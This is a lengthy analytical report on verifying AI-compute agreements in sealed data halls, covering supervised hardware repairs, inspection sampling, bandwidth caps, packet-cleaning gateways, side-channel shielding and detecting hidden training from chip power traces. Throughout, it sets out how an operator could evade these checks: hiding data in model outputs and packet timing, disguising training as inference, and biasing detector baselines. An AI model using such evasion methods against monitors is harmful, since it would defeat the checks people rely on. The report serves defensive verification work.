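Errors in the record would be common enough to matter. Wen and colleagues mention that Google's repair data sometimes lists the wrong action. At Lablup's cluster, staff replaced some hardware but did not renew the chips' software licences, so the servers could not rejoin the cluster and attempts to restart training failed for hours. A similar mistake in a monitored hall would leave a chip whose serial number did not match the list, and inspectors would have to find out whether the mismatch was a clerical error.

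Supervision need not slow repairs much. At Google, a machine usually waits longer for a technician than for its tests. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that an operator of early-generation AI hardware cut the average turnaround of a failed server from 55.5 hours to about 5 by automating the process, and that the main remaining delay was the outside vendor's schedule. An extra half-hour for supervision would add little if inspectors were already on site, but they would become the bottleneck if they had to travel.

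### What a second person can and cannot prevent

The practice of entering in pairs comes from the two-person rule, which the US military developed for nuclear weapons. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In 2013, the US National Security Agency said it would apply a version of the rule to its system administrators, after the contractor Edward Snowden copied large numbers of secret files.

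Inspectors in a data hall need to understand the repair they are checking, because one who can't tell a network card from a storage adapter can confirm only that a visit took place. This makes it harder to find inspectors for repairs than to staff a gate.

The two-person rule cannot stop two people who agree to cheat, and even loyalty between colleagues can weaken it. In 2014, the US Air Force found that dozens of missile launch officers at one base, who worked in pairs under the rule, had cheated on proficiency tests or kept quiet about colleagues who did.

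Suppose that 1 percent of technicians and 1 percent of inspectors would help to smuggle in a part. If they were paired at random, both would be corrupt in one pair in 10,000. At 20 repairs a day, that is one such repair every 500 days. But the operator can choose a technician who will follow orders, which leaves only the inspector's honesty to protect the repair. One repair in 100 would then have a corrupt inspector, or about one every five days.

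Sending two inspectors from different organisations would restore the one in 10,000, as long as nobody could bribe or threaten both through the same channel. The verifier should also choose them at random on the day, so that the operator can't save a forbidden repair for a friendly inspector. Cankaya expects the operator to want mixed teams too, because an inspector beside an open server could steal secrets or plant a device.

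A second person also doesn't help if both people are honest but the new part arrived with something hidden inside it. Finding it requires inspecting the part itself.

### How many parts to check

Inspectors could examine a random sample of the replacement parts. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) gives the formula behind the sampling calculations for chips and network records:

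*P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Here *P* is the chance of finding at least one altered part, *p* is the share of parts that are altered, and *n* is the number of parts checked. With 300 checks and 1 percent of parts altered, the formula gives the same 95 percent as before.

The formula holds only if every check of an altered part finds the alteration. If a check succeeds with probability *d*, the share that inspectors can detect falls from *p* to *p × d*, and the formula becomes *P = 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ*. With 1 percent of parts altered, the effect is large:

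| Chance that a check recognises an altered part | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 20% | 45% | About 1,500 |
| 5% | 14% | About 6,000 |

At 20 repairs a day, accumulating 6,000 parts would take 300 days. Checking all 1,800 parts from one quarter would not be enough. Eighteen of them would be altered, and with a 5 percent chance of recognising each one, inspectors would have only a 60 percent chance of finding at least one.

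Even this calculation may be too optimistic, because it assumes that each miss happens by chance. An operator who owned the same X-ray machine could keep redesigning a hidden device until it no longer showed up. Every copy would then pass, so X-raying more parts would not help. Inspectors need several kinds of examination, and the operator should not know which one a part will get.

MIRI ranks the inspection options by how invasive they are. Inspectors can spot obvious violations by looking at a device from outside. Opening it can expose an undeclared drive but causes some downtime. They can also X-ray it to look for differences from a reference unit, as inspectors of counterfeit electronics already do. Destructive testing in a laboratory gives specialists almost unlimited time to examine a part. MIRI doesn't know whether even this would give inspectors the advantage over the best-hidden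 devices.

Destroying whole racks would be a poor use of money. A sample of ten would cost $40 million at MIRI's assumed price of $4 million a rack, and if 1 percent of the racks were altered, it would have less than a 10 percent chance of including one. Destroying 300 individual chips would cost roughly $9 million, at the 2025 price of about $31,000 for each H100 and its share of the server. That is about 0.3 percent of the price of the hall, although an operator would not want to pay it every quarter.

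A cheater may need only one altered part. If inspectors checked 300 of the 1,800 parts, they would have a 17 percent chance of choosing it. If they always recognised an altered part, their chance of catching it would also be 17 percent, above the 10 percent that deterred the operator in the earlier example. If they recognised it only half the time, that chance would fall to about 8 percent. Small parts that rarely need replacing, such as network cards and storage drives, may therefore be worth checking every time.

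### Fewer reasons to open the door

The operator could reduce the traffic by keeping spare parts inside the seal. It could deliver three months' supply at once, and the verifier could pick some at random for destruction before the rest went into a locked store. Inspectors would then examine one large delivery instead of parts arriving every day, though technicians would still enter as often as before. The operator also could not send in a special part for a particular repair.

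The store of spares would itself be a risk. About a third of the interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list involved the AI chip or its memory. If a third of the store's 1,800 parts were AI chips, it would hold 600. By MIRI's figures, 600 H100s could complete a banned training run in under three weeks. The inspectors would have to count the spares as carefully as the chips in the racks.

The operator could also save repairs for fixed days. With weekly repairs, a failed server would wait three and a half days on average, so about 70 would be out of use at any time, or 0.6 percent of the hall. Monthly repairs would raise the average to about 300 servers, or 2.4 percent, and quarterly repairs to about 900, or 7 percent. Many operators keep spare capacity anyway. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, estimate that large systems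 need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cope with failures.

With weekly repairs, the doors could stay shut for most of the week, but technicians would have 140 servers to repair when the doors opened. If each server took a pair of technicians two hours, 35 pairs would have to work a full eight-hour day. With that many people in the hall, someone could more easily reach a rack without permission. Spreading the work over two or three days would make the technicians easier for inspectors to watch.

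Robots might replace people on some of these visits. Google often begins a repair by disconnecting and reconnecting a part, and a robot that could do only this might avoid many entries. But as of November 2026, the system that Wen and colleagues describe still gives instructions to human technicians. A robot would also need repairs, and the other side would not trust it because one side would have supplied its chips and software. It would be easier to trust if it could reach only certain slots and both sides' cameras recorded every movement.

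The last option is to leave broken hardware where it is. Modern Nvidia chips already do this on a small scale when part of their memory fails. They can substitute a spare row of memory cells, and some models can mark the bad area as unusable without a reset. But staff at the Delta supercomputer in Illinois, where Cui and colleagues gathered their data, replace chips whose memory repairs fail repeatedly.

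Servers tolerate faults less well, because one broken component usually puts the whole machine out of service. *Oobleck* (2025) proposes accelerators that keep running at reduced speed after a fault. In its model, if each fault removed only half of an accelerator's performance, the operator would need to buy 50 percent fewer replacements. Standby servers can take over a failed machine's work immediately, as in *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), a simulator for planning large clusters. They keep the job running, but the hall's working capacity still gradually shrinks.

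### Project Natick and the hall that nobody enters

Microsoft has tested a data centre that nobody could enter. In 2018, its Project Natick lowered a sealed steel cylinder full of servers onto the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it there for about two years without replacing anything. Six of the 855 servers failed, compared with eight of 135 in a similar group on land, so the failure rate underwater was about one-eighth of the rate on land.

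Microsoft's team suspected two causes. It had filled the cylinder with dry nitrogen, which is less corrosive than air, and nobody was inside to knock against the equipment. Both would be useful in a sealed hall. A technician would need an air supply to enter a hall full of nitrogen, and an oxygen sensor might detect an open door.

The result is encouraging but imprecise. With only 14 failures in total, the true difference could plausibly be a factor of 3 to 24. The machines were ordinary cloud servers, which run cooler than AI servers and have fewer fast connections that can fail. Microsoft has since said that it is not building more underwater data centres, so there is no larger trial.

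IBM's rates give an idea of what would happen to an AI hall without repairs. If 2 percent of the working servers failed for good each month, the share still working after three years would be 0.98³⁶, or 48 percent. At 5 percent a month, it would be only 16 percent. The losses would be much smaller if the hall matched Natick's improvement, or if each failure disabled one chip instead of all eight:

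| Hall without repairs | Capacity lost after three years, at 2% a month | At 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Every failed server stays off | 52% | 84% |
| Failures fall to one-eighth, as in Natick | 9% | 20% |
| Each failure disables one chip in eight | 9% | 20% |
| Both improvements together | 1% | 3% |

The first row is probably too pessimistic, since some of IBM's failures may have needed only minor attention. The last row requires servers that operators can't buy today. Even so, a permanently closed hall of existing AI servers would lose far too much capacity for most operators to accept.

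Avoiding repairs would also cost far more than inspecting them. At a loss of 2 percent a month, the hall would provide an average of 71 percent of its original capacity over the three years. To make up for that, the operator would have to start with about 41 percent more chips, which would cost $1.3 billion for a hall of 100,000 H100s. Assigning two inspectors for an hour and a half to each of 20 daily repairs would take about 21,900 hours of work a year, which a team of 13 could cover. Even at $130,000 a year each, the top of the range for international inspectors, their pay would come to about $5 million over three years.

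Cameras, scanners and delays would add to this, but probably not enough to close the gap. Supervised repair is therefore the realistic choice for existing hardware, unless a government believes inspectors could not detect a bad part. A closed hall might make sense for a smaller number of especially sensitive machines.

### Measurements that would narrow the estimates

The easiest improvement would be for operators to publish how many parts they replace. Their failure records show what interrupted a training job, but the people drafting an agreement need to know how often someone opened a server, what they took out and whether the old part was broken. A year of such figures from one rack-scale system would replace the estimate of 20 repairs a day with a measured rate.

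A trial could then measure how well inspectors supervise the work. A hall of 1,000 servers would have about 144 repairs in 90 days at the rate assumed here. The organisers could alter 30 of the replacement parts, for example by adding storage to a network card or hiding a transmitter in a power supply. The inspectors would not know how many had been altered. If they found 24, the true detection rate would probably be between 63 and 90 percent. As in the proposed test of seals, the attackers should have several months to practise, this time with the inspectors' scanners.

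Some of the repairs should also test whether collusion would be caught. The organisers could ask a technician and an inspector to make a swap together and hide it, then see whether the second inspector, the cameras or the parts record exposed them.

Natick's result needs to be tested separately on AI hardware. An operator could put 125 identical servers in each of two rooms. One room would be filled with nitrogen and locked for a year, while the other would be run and repaired normally. At IBM's rates, between 27 and 57 of the original servers in the ordinary room would fail. If the locked room had the same advantage as Natick's cylinder, between four and nine of its servers would fail.

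## Can the information crossing the boundary be bounded?

The doors stay shut between repairs, but data still leaves a working hall all day through the cables that the agreement allows. It could also escape along unapproved paths, such as radio waves or the power supply. The verifier can't cut this flow to zero, so the practical aim is a limit low enough that whatever gets through doesn't matter. The evidence consists of calculations from service traffic, laboratory measurements of individual leaks, and design studies. Nobody has publicly tested the whole boundary on a working AI hall.

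### What a text service needs

A cap on a link's data rate should sit a little above what honest customers use. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* derives one from Google's traffic. It combines the 480 trillion tokens a month that Google announced in May 2025 (a token is a word or part of one) with an estimate that Google had computing power equal to about 3 million H100s in late 2025. At the equivalent of 100 H100s per rack, that makes 30,000 racks, each handling about 6,000 tokens a second. At just over three bytes a token, this is about 20 kilobytes a second per rack. The essay mistakenly prints 12 billion tokens a second where its own inputs give 6,000.

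The proposed cap is 100 kilobytes a second per rack in each direction, which leaves a fivefold margin for busy periods. A summary table in the same essay gives 100 kilobits, but that is only 12.5 kilobytes, too slow even for the average traffic. A one-terabyte model would take 116 days to cross the link at 100 kilobytes a second, compared with two and a half years at 100 kilobits.

Cankaya's estimate is much higher. A unit of 256 chips running at the speeds that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published for its own servers would produce 385,000 output tokens a second. Chatbot services often send each token separately, with labels and formatting that bring it to about 250 bytes, so the unit would send out 96 megabytes (0.77 gigabits) a second. MIRI similarly expects a pod to need a few gigabits a second.

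The two estimates differ by a factor of about 4,800, which breaks down as follows:

| | From Google's traffic | From DeepSeek's servers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the unit | 100 | 256 | 2.6 |
| Tokens per chip per second | 62 | 1,500 | 24 |
| Bytes per token | 3.2 | 250 | 77 |
| Data rate | 20 kilobytes a second | 96 megabytes a second | 4,800 |

Google's figure for tokens per chip is lower than DeepSeek's because it averages over all of Google's chips, including any that were training models or idle, while DeepSeek's describes servers busy answering requests. A cap has to allow for busy servers, so Google's average is probably too low to use as the cap for a hall that only serves customers.

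The labels wrapped around the text are the largest factor in the bandwidth the hall needs. The operator could send out bare text and add the labels on a computer outside the hall, and Cankaya's unit would then need only about 1.5 megabytes a second. A verifier could reasonably ask for this change before agreeing to a cap in gigabits.

In Cankaya's tests, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much data per chip-hour as a language model. A cap set for text would be too low for such an image generator, so an operator that sells both text and image generation might need to keep them in separate halls.

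### What a cap can and can't stop

Even a tight cap leaves room for theft on the scale of a model:

| Cap on one link | Time for a one-terabyte model to cross it |
|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days |
| 1.5 megabytes a second | 7.7 days |
| 96 megabytes a second | 2.9 hours |

The operator could also split the model over many links. A hall of 8,192 H100s would fill about 82 racks of 100 GPUs each. If each rack sent a different piece at 100 kilobytes a second, the whole terabyte would leave the hall in 34 hours. A second cap on the hall's outside connection would help, but it can't be lower than what customers need. At the average of 20 kilobytes a second per rack, the model would still leave in a week. A cap therefore only delays the transfer, and something else has to check that the traffic is what the operator says it is.

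To help enforce a cap, the operator could replace fast cables with slower ones, which are easy to inspect. But the copper connections that the essay suggests still carry about 100 megabytes a second, a thousand times the proposed cap, so the verifier would also need to install a simple meter that raises an alarm when the rate is too high. The agreement has to fix the period over which the meter averages the rate, because a limit of 100 kilobytes a second averaged over a day would allow a single burst of 8.6 gigabytes.

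New models need an exception, because loading a terabyte at the capped speed would take the same 116 days. The essay proposes a separate fast channel for approved models that doesn't count towards the limit. A data diode would suit that channel. In Cankaya's design, the sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. An optical isolator between them blocks light travelling backwards. The operator can also monitor the line with splitters, and any signal in the wrong direction would be evidence of tampering.

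Cankaya intended this diode to protect the operator's secrets when the verifier sends challenges to the isolated room. On a channel for loading models, it would instead protect the verifier by preventing data from leaving the hall over the fast inbound line. Someone would still have to check the incoming file's hash to confirm that it is the approved model. A hall that answers questions also needs an outbound link, and a diode can't make that link safe.

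### Taps on fast and slow links

The engineering is fairly easy on the outside links. An active tap receives the signal and sends on a fresh copy, which adds a small delay that a chatbot's users wouldn't notice. Cankaya calculates that an ordinary 10-gigabit network card could monitor the 256-chip unit using less than 10 percent of its capacity. A broken tap would cut the unit off from its customers, so each tap needs a backup.

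The links between chips are too fast and too sensitive to delay for this method, so the verifier would use passive fibre splitters there, which weaken the original signal. Diverting 10 percent of the light weakens it by about 0.5 decibels (dB), a scale on which every 10 dB is a factor of ten. Some links have little light to spare. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres showing that received light varies widely, and concludes that even a 0.5 dB loss would noticeably raise the failure rate across a large fleet.

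The fibre-optics manufacturer Corning, which has tested its own passive taps on 400-gigabit links, warns that connectors use up the margin as well. One common type can add 0.25 dB of loss and another 0.6 dB, so a tap that works on a laboratory bench might fail after a few patch panels. According to Cankaya's June draft, Amodo has compared several kinds of tap and is investigating whether passive splitting works at modern link speeds under realistic conditions. The result will determine whether taps inside the hall are a near-term option.

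Copper cables are harder to tap, because nobody can passively split an electrical signal at these speeds. The newest racks connect their chips with copper, and tapping those connections would require the manufacturer's help and at least a year of preparation. Some Google pods link more than 9,000 chips with an optical system that is also poorly suited to splitters. For such hardware, a tap may be practical only on the outside link, so it is more important to know what could be hidden in the traffic there.

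### Cleaning the traffic

Data travels in packets, each with a header that contains addresses and numbers used to manage the transfer. The sender's software chooses some of these numbers freely, so an operator could use them to carry a message. The operator could also encode a message in the exact time each packet leaves.

Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose a gateway that cleans the traffic as well as hashing it. The gateway replaces header numbers that the sender can choose freely with random ones, sets unused space to zero, and holds packets for a few milliseconds so that it can release them on a fixed schedule. Computer scientists call such a device an active warden.

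Anyone who chose the random numbers alone could hide a message in them, so the two sides must generate them together. Each side's device commits to a list of random bits before it sees the other's list, and then both reveal their lists. The gateway compares the lists bit by bit, using a 0 where they match and a 1 where they differ. The result is random if at least one side chose its bits at random, and both sides can check that the gateway used it.

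Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much information could still get through. If packets are held for 10 milliseconds on a 100-gigabit link, the operator could send about 19 bits per interval, or 1,900 bits a second, by varying how many packets leave in each one. The order of packets from different customers could carry far more. If the gateway sends a fixed number of packets for each connection in a set order, the operator can signal only by opening and closing connections.

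An operator could also send information by faking breakdowns and choosing where an answer stops. In a cluster of 200,000 chips with about 96 genuine failures a day, this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day without raising the failure rate.

These figures are calculations, and the gateway doesn't exist as hardware. A software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of the speed of one 100-gigabit link. This gap is less of a concern because researchers at Rice University have already built an active warden for links of that speed from a programmable network switch, although their device assumes that one party owns and trusts it. The secure hardware also has a precedent in a network card made by the German company Infodas, which is approved for German, EU and NATO networks up to the SECRET level. That card protects its owner from outsiders, whereas the gateway would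 have to be secure against the hall's owner.

The gateway barely restricts incoming information. Because customers can type whatever they like, Cankaya and colleagues put no limit on hidden instructions in customers' requests. Their scheme depends on stopping the results of those instructions on the way out.

### Messages hidden in the answers

The largest leak on the approved link is the text. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a random number is used to pick one. If the operator records the starting value, or seed, that produced the random numbers, the verifier can run the model again and predict each token. But chips round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order, so the prediction is sometimes wrong even when the operator is honest. If the verifier tolerates these mismatches, the operator can occasionally substitute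 a different token without being caught, and can encode data in those substitutions.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure and limit how much data can be hidden in a model's output. They tested it on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. On the largest, their checks left less than 0.5 percent of the output's capacity available for hidden data. In their example of a server that sends out about a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

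Cankaya and colleagues apply the same result to a much larger cluster. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and each token can hide about 0.1 bits, the cluster could leak 40 megabits a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak in less than three days. The two calculations are consistent because the cluster's output has about 70 times the capacity of the traffic in the first example, so a limit expressed as a percentage protects a small service much better than a large one.

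The rate would be 40 megabits if every chip were running at full capacity and the operator controlled every answer. A real operator would achieve a lower rate, but even a hundredth of 40 megabits would carry a terabyte out of the hall in less than eight months.

The best remedy is to make re-execution exact, so the verifier no longer has to tolerate mismatches. Cankaya argues that this is possible if the operator records the type of chip, the model's weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests they processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment. DeepSeek has released software designed to give identical results however requests are grouped, reportedly with little loss of speed. Exact re-execution is therefore an engineering problem that people are already solving for other reasons.

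Re-execution would not explain all the traffic. Servers also report temperatures, fan speeds and precise times, which the verifier can't calculate from anything else. The operator could send fewer of these reports, round the numbers and put them in a fixed format. In the April research note on taps, Cankaya guesses that strict rules like these might reduce the hidden capacity of the outside link to about 100 bits a second for a 100,000-chip cluster. That is 400,000 times less than the worst case for the larger cluster, and most of the difference probably depends on whether re-execution is exact. Cankaya calls these estimates informed guesses and had no data on the contents of real traffic at the edge of an AI data centre, which any large operator could supply from a week of its own records.

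*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* turns the same idea into a rule. The operator has to show that an approved computation on the recorded inputs predicts a randomly chosen output well. The better the prediction, the less unexplained information the output can carry. Negotiators can then bargain over a numerical limit on that information, which is more useful than a promise that there is none.

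### Paths that nobody approved

All this work on the approved links is wasted if information can go around them. MIRI's May 2026 survey, which Cankaya also wrote, groups the possible paths by what carries the signal. The speeds below come mostly from laboratory experiments with equipment built for the purpose, and none comes from an AI hall:

| Path | Speed in the survey | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
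| Radio | 100 kilobits a second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall | Metal enclosure, added radio noise |
| Sound in air | 180 kilobits a second over 6 metres | Metal panels, bends in air ducts, microphones |
| Sound in solids | 17 megabits a second through 6 centimetres of steel | Air gaps between racks, vibration-absorbing mounts |
| Power lines | Several megabits a second | Filters, added electrical noise |
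| Coolant | Hundreds of kilobits a second or more (an estimate) | Electrical grounding, a break in the water column |
| Hidden fibre | Potentially as fast as an approved fibre | Inspection, light sensors |
| Carried media | A whole drive at once | Searches at the gate |

Magnetic fields can pass through metal walls, but only at low frequencies. The survey cites an experiment that reached 40 bits a second over 1.5 metres. It leaves out magnetism and heat because physical limits already keep both channels slow.

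Cankaya's April note called these paths a negligible risk, given some basic defences, and put the fastest radio leak from computer memory at about 1,000 bits a second at 3 metres. Cankaya's survey a month later included a demonstration 100 times faster, through a wall, and described correspondingly more elaborate defences. Because the estimate changed so much in a month, it would be unwise to base a treaty on the current one without testing it.

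### How shielding and noise shrink a channel

The Shannon–Hartley law gives the greatest rate at which anyone can send information through a noisy channel:

*C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)*

*C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* is the bandwidth in hertz, *S* is the signal power at the receiver, and *N* is the noise power there. The law holds however clever the sender is. The verifier can reduce *S* with a shield and increase *N* by adding noise.

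Suppose a hidden radio could use a band 1 gigahertz wide, and its signal would normally arrive as strong as the background noise:

| What the verifier has done | S/N | Most that could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 billion bits a second |
| Put up a shield that weakens the signal 1,000 times | 0.001 | 1.4 million bits a second |
| Also made the noise 1,600 times stronger | 0.0000006 | 900 bits a second |

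The shield contributes 30 dB and the noise 32 dB, for a total of 62 dB. When the signal is this weak, capacity is proportional to *S/N*. A badly fitted door that let through 100 times as much signal would raise the limit from 900 to 90,000 bits a second.

The gains from shielding and noise multiply only if the noise is added on the receiver's side of the shield. In MIRI's example design, the noise transmitters sit inside the metal enclosure, so the walls weaken the noise along with the signal. For a receiver outside the building, the enclosure might therefore add little protection beyond the noise. The full benefit would apply to a receiver in a neighbouring pod with its own noise transmitter. The survey's formula doesn't account for where the noise is added, so the figure for each path would need to be recalculated for the actual layout.

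The verifier can also force the operator to keep any hidden transmitter's signal weak, by placing sensors inside the enclosure to detect unexpected signals. These sensors can still work despite the added noise. The verifier can switch the noise off for moments too short for the transmitter to exploit, or subtract it from the sensor readings, which is possible because the verifier's own device generates it. In one experiment with ordinary radios, subtraction reduced the noise by 39 dB.

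According to MIRI, tests suggest that some enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification weaken radio signals by 100 dB over a wide range of frequencies, which would be more than enough in this example. But an AI pod needs openings for air, water, power and fibre, each of which could leak signals. MIRI would route all four through metal channels with at least two right-angle bends, and would accept a cheaper enclosure that weakens signals less.

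Power cables are harder to treat because a filter has to let the electricity through. Commercial filters block high frequencies well but typically leave a band of several kilohertz open. With a 10-kilohertz band and a signal as strong as the noise, each cable could carry 10,000 bits a second. If the signal were 100 times stronger than the noise, it could carry about 67,000. A pod with 64 filtered cables could therefore leak between 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits a second. MIRI expects that added noise and sensors could reduce this to tens of bits a second per cable, or a total in the low thousands for the pod. The design needs a rate that low, but the estimate is still only a calculation.

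### Is a few kilobits a second low enough?

MIRI argues that the verifier doesn't have to stop every leak. If total leakage only has to stay below 10 kilobits a second, sheet metal, filters and sensors that factories can already make should be good enough. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, is 70 gigabytes. Moving it out at 5 kilobits a second would take more than three years, and by then the model would probably be out of date.

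A slow leak also gives the verifier many chances to notice it. If inspections and sensors had a 1 percent chance of exposing the leak each week, they would have about an 84 percent chance of exposing it before the transfer finished. That is well above the 10 percent needed to deter the operator in the earlier example.

The argument is persuasive for large models. It is much weaker for anything small:

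| What leaks | Size | Time at 5 kilobits a second | Time at 40 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 0.05 seconds | Almost instant |
| A long technical report | 1 megabyte | 27 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| A small specialised model | 3 gigabytes | 56 days | 10 minutes |
| A model with 70 billion weights | 70 gigabytes | 3.5 years | 4 hours |
| A one-terabyte model | 1 terabyte | 51 years | 2.3 days |

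At 5 kilobits a second, about 54 megabytes would leave the hall every day, or roughly nine million English words. An operator using the hall to look for weaknesses in a rival's computer systems would need to get only a few pages out. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say the verifier needs other evidence of what the chips are doing, such as data from taps inside the hall or an account of how busy the chips are.

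The limit also depends on which boundary it applies to. MIRI aims for kilobits a second per rack or pod, and its example pod has eight racks of 72 chips. A hall of 100,000 chips would have about 174 such pods. If each pod leaked a different piece of the 70-gigabyte model at 5 kilobits a second, the whole model would leak in about a week. An outer shield around the building could reduce this, but the agreement would have to state a limit for the whole hall, and the builders would have to meet it at that level.

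Someone who carried a one-terabyte drive out the door once a year would move as much data as a continuous leak of about 250 kilobits a second, which is 50 times the rate in MIRI's example. Until re-execution is exact, the approved link could be worse, since 40 megabits a second is 8,000 times the rate in MIRI's example. It would make sense for a verifier with a limited budget to fix the replay of answers and the searches at the gate before shielding the coolant pipes.

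The isolated room needs a much stricter limit, because even a few bits leaked to the verifier could matter. But the room is small, so the operator could afford heavier shielding and closer guarding there than in the main hall.

The kilobit figure rests on a three-week desk study. Nobody has built the proposed enclosure and asked a skilled team to get data out of it. The study is cautious in one respect, since real equipment never quite reaches the Shannon–Hartley limit. But the calculated limit is only as accurate as the values of *S* and *N*, and nobody has measured how strong a signal could be in a room full of noisy servers without the verifier's sensors detecting it. MIRI itself expects that governments would want attackers to test a prototype before they relied on it.

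### A trial with files of known size

A prototype could be one pod with its enclosure, filters, sensors and gateway, running an ordinary text service. The organisers should first measure the defences directly. They could place a transmitter of known strength inside, measure what reaches the outside at each frequency, and repeat this for sound and for every cable and pipe. They could then turn the transmitter down until the verifier's sensors no longer detected it. Together with the noise level at the receiver, these measurements would supply the missing values for the Shannon–Hartley law, which would give an upper limit on the rate of information leaving the pod that doesn't depend on the attackers' skill.

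The attackers would then try to move three files out of the pod: a 256-bit key, a one-megabyte report and a three-gigabyte model. The most useful result would be how much of each file arrived correctly before the first alarm. A path that carries 50 kilobits a second but triggers an alarm within a minute leaks less than half a megabyte, while one that carries 1 kilobit a second unnoticed for 90 days leaks almost a gigabyte. The attackers should be free to use several paths at once, because separate limits on each path give little indication of the total.

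The organisers should repeat the test with the enclosure open for a repair, with one filter missing and with one noise transmitter broken. They should also tell some attackers, but not others, exactly how sensitive the sensors are. MIRI suggests that secrecy about the sensors would help deter cheating, and comparing the two groups would show how much of the protection is lost when attackers know the sensitivity. Several months of honest operation would show how often a failing fan or power supply sets off an alarm.

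The same files should also go out through the approved link, hidden in the service's answers. One pod produces far less text than a full hall, so the organisers should report the hidden bits per token and scale that rate up to a full hall. At 0.1 bits per token, the cluster of 200,000 chips would leak 40 megabits a second. To cut that to 5 kilobits a second, the verifier would have to explain the answers precisely enough to let through only about one hidden bit per 80,000 tokens.

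## What can be computed inside a hall that stays sealed?

A hall could pass every check described so far and still train a banned model, because walls, gates and cable limits control what moves in and out but don't restrict what the chips inside compute. The evidence on whether a verifier would notice comes mostly from measurements on single chips and small servers, a simulation of a data centre's power supply, and rough estimates. Nobody has published a test on a full hall.

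### A month of training behind a closed door

Suppose a sealed hall holds 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100 in a 16-bit number format. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40 percent of that speed. In 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, the hall performs

*100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10²⁶ operations*

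Anthropic said in December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than this. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, note that 10²⁶ was also the level above which the US government required developers to report training runs, until it dropped the rule in January 2025. The hall would pass the MIRI draft's much lower limit of 10²⁴ in about seven hours. (MIRI's own figure of under three hours assumes a faster number format.)

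During that month, only electricity and heat have to cross the wall. A training text of 10 trillion tokens, at just over three bytes each, takes up about 32 terabytes, which the operator could have stored in the hall before the inspectors sealed the doors. A successful run also requires good algorithms and skilled staff, but an operator with 100,000 AI chips probably has both.

The finished model doesn't have to leave the hall either. At 100 kilobytes a second, a large model would take months to cross the approved link, but a 1,000-word answer would take less than a tenth of a second. The operator's staff could pose as customers, send questions to the hidden model and receive its answers as ordinary text. The verifier therefore needs evidence about what is being computed inside the hall.

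### What the electric current shows

Inference runs only a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and an update that changes the weights. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference. During the update, the chip mostly moves data, and the current it draws drops briefly.

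In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) looked for these differences with a current probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

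They then disguised training as inference in four ways and recorded another 680 traces. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained only on the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the traces for three of the disguises. For the fourth, which mixed updates to a small part of the model with real inference, it caught 48 to 88 percent. Adding a rule that detects the brief drop in current raised this to at least 98 percent, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule after seeing the disguise, and an operator who knew the rule could look for a way around it. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a 30-day run would take 42 to 98 days.

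Rahman and Tajdari tested how well a classifier could detect training that was disguised as other work. The classifier used the chips' own readings of power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second on nine types of Nvidia chip. Over five rounds, they improved the disguises and then the classifier. The classifier reached 98.2 percent accuracy overall, but it wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work as training. In the last round, the attackers could study the previous classifier. Even after retraining on similar attacks, the new classifier caught only 43 to 87 percent of the disguises it had not seen.

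Training spread over several chips was harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of it. This is encouraging because a large run needs thousands of chips, although the biggest machines tested had only eight. The readings come from hardware the operator controls, so they are useful only if the operator can't fake them, a problem that an outside probe avoids.

### Learning what honest work looks like

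The verifier could instead record only the permitted work and treat anything different as suspicious. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The detector was built from the chip's current while idle or doing inference, with no examples of training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

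The test used a very small model and disguises that did not adapt to the detector. It also left out the type of disguise that had worked best in the two earlier studies. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be a harmless calculation.

The reference recording is the weak point because the operator runs the chip while the verifier records it. If some training gets into the recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and fail to raise the alarm. In one of Kimpson's tests, this happened when training made up about 5 percent of the recordings used to set the alarm level. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording, repeat it over several days, and later run some training to check that the alarm still works.

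One false alarm every 8.8 hours is a good rate for one chip, but 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Putting probes on only 300 randomly chosen chips would cut that to 34 an hour. A large training run would set off many probes at once, so inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms. This would fail if false alarms also came in clusters, for example when the operator installed new software across the hall.

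### A power meter for the whole building

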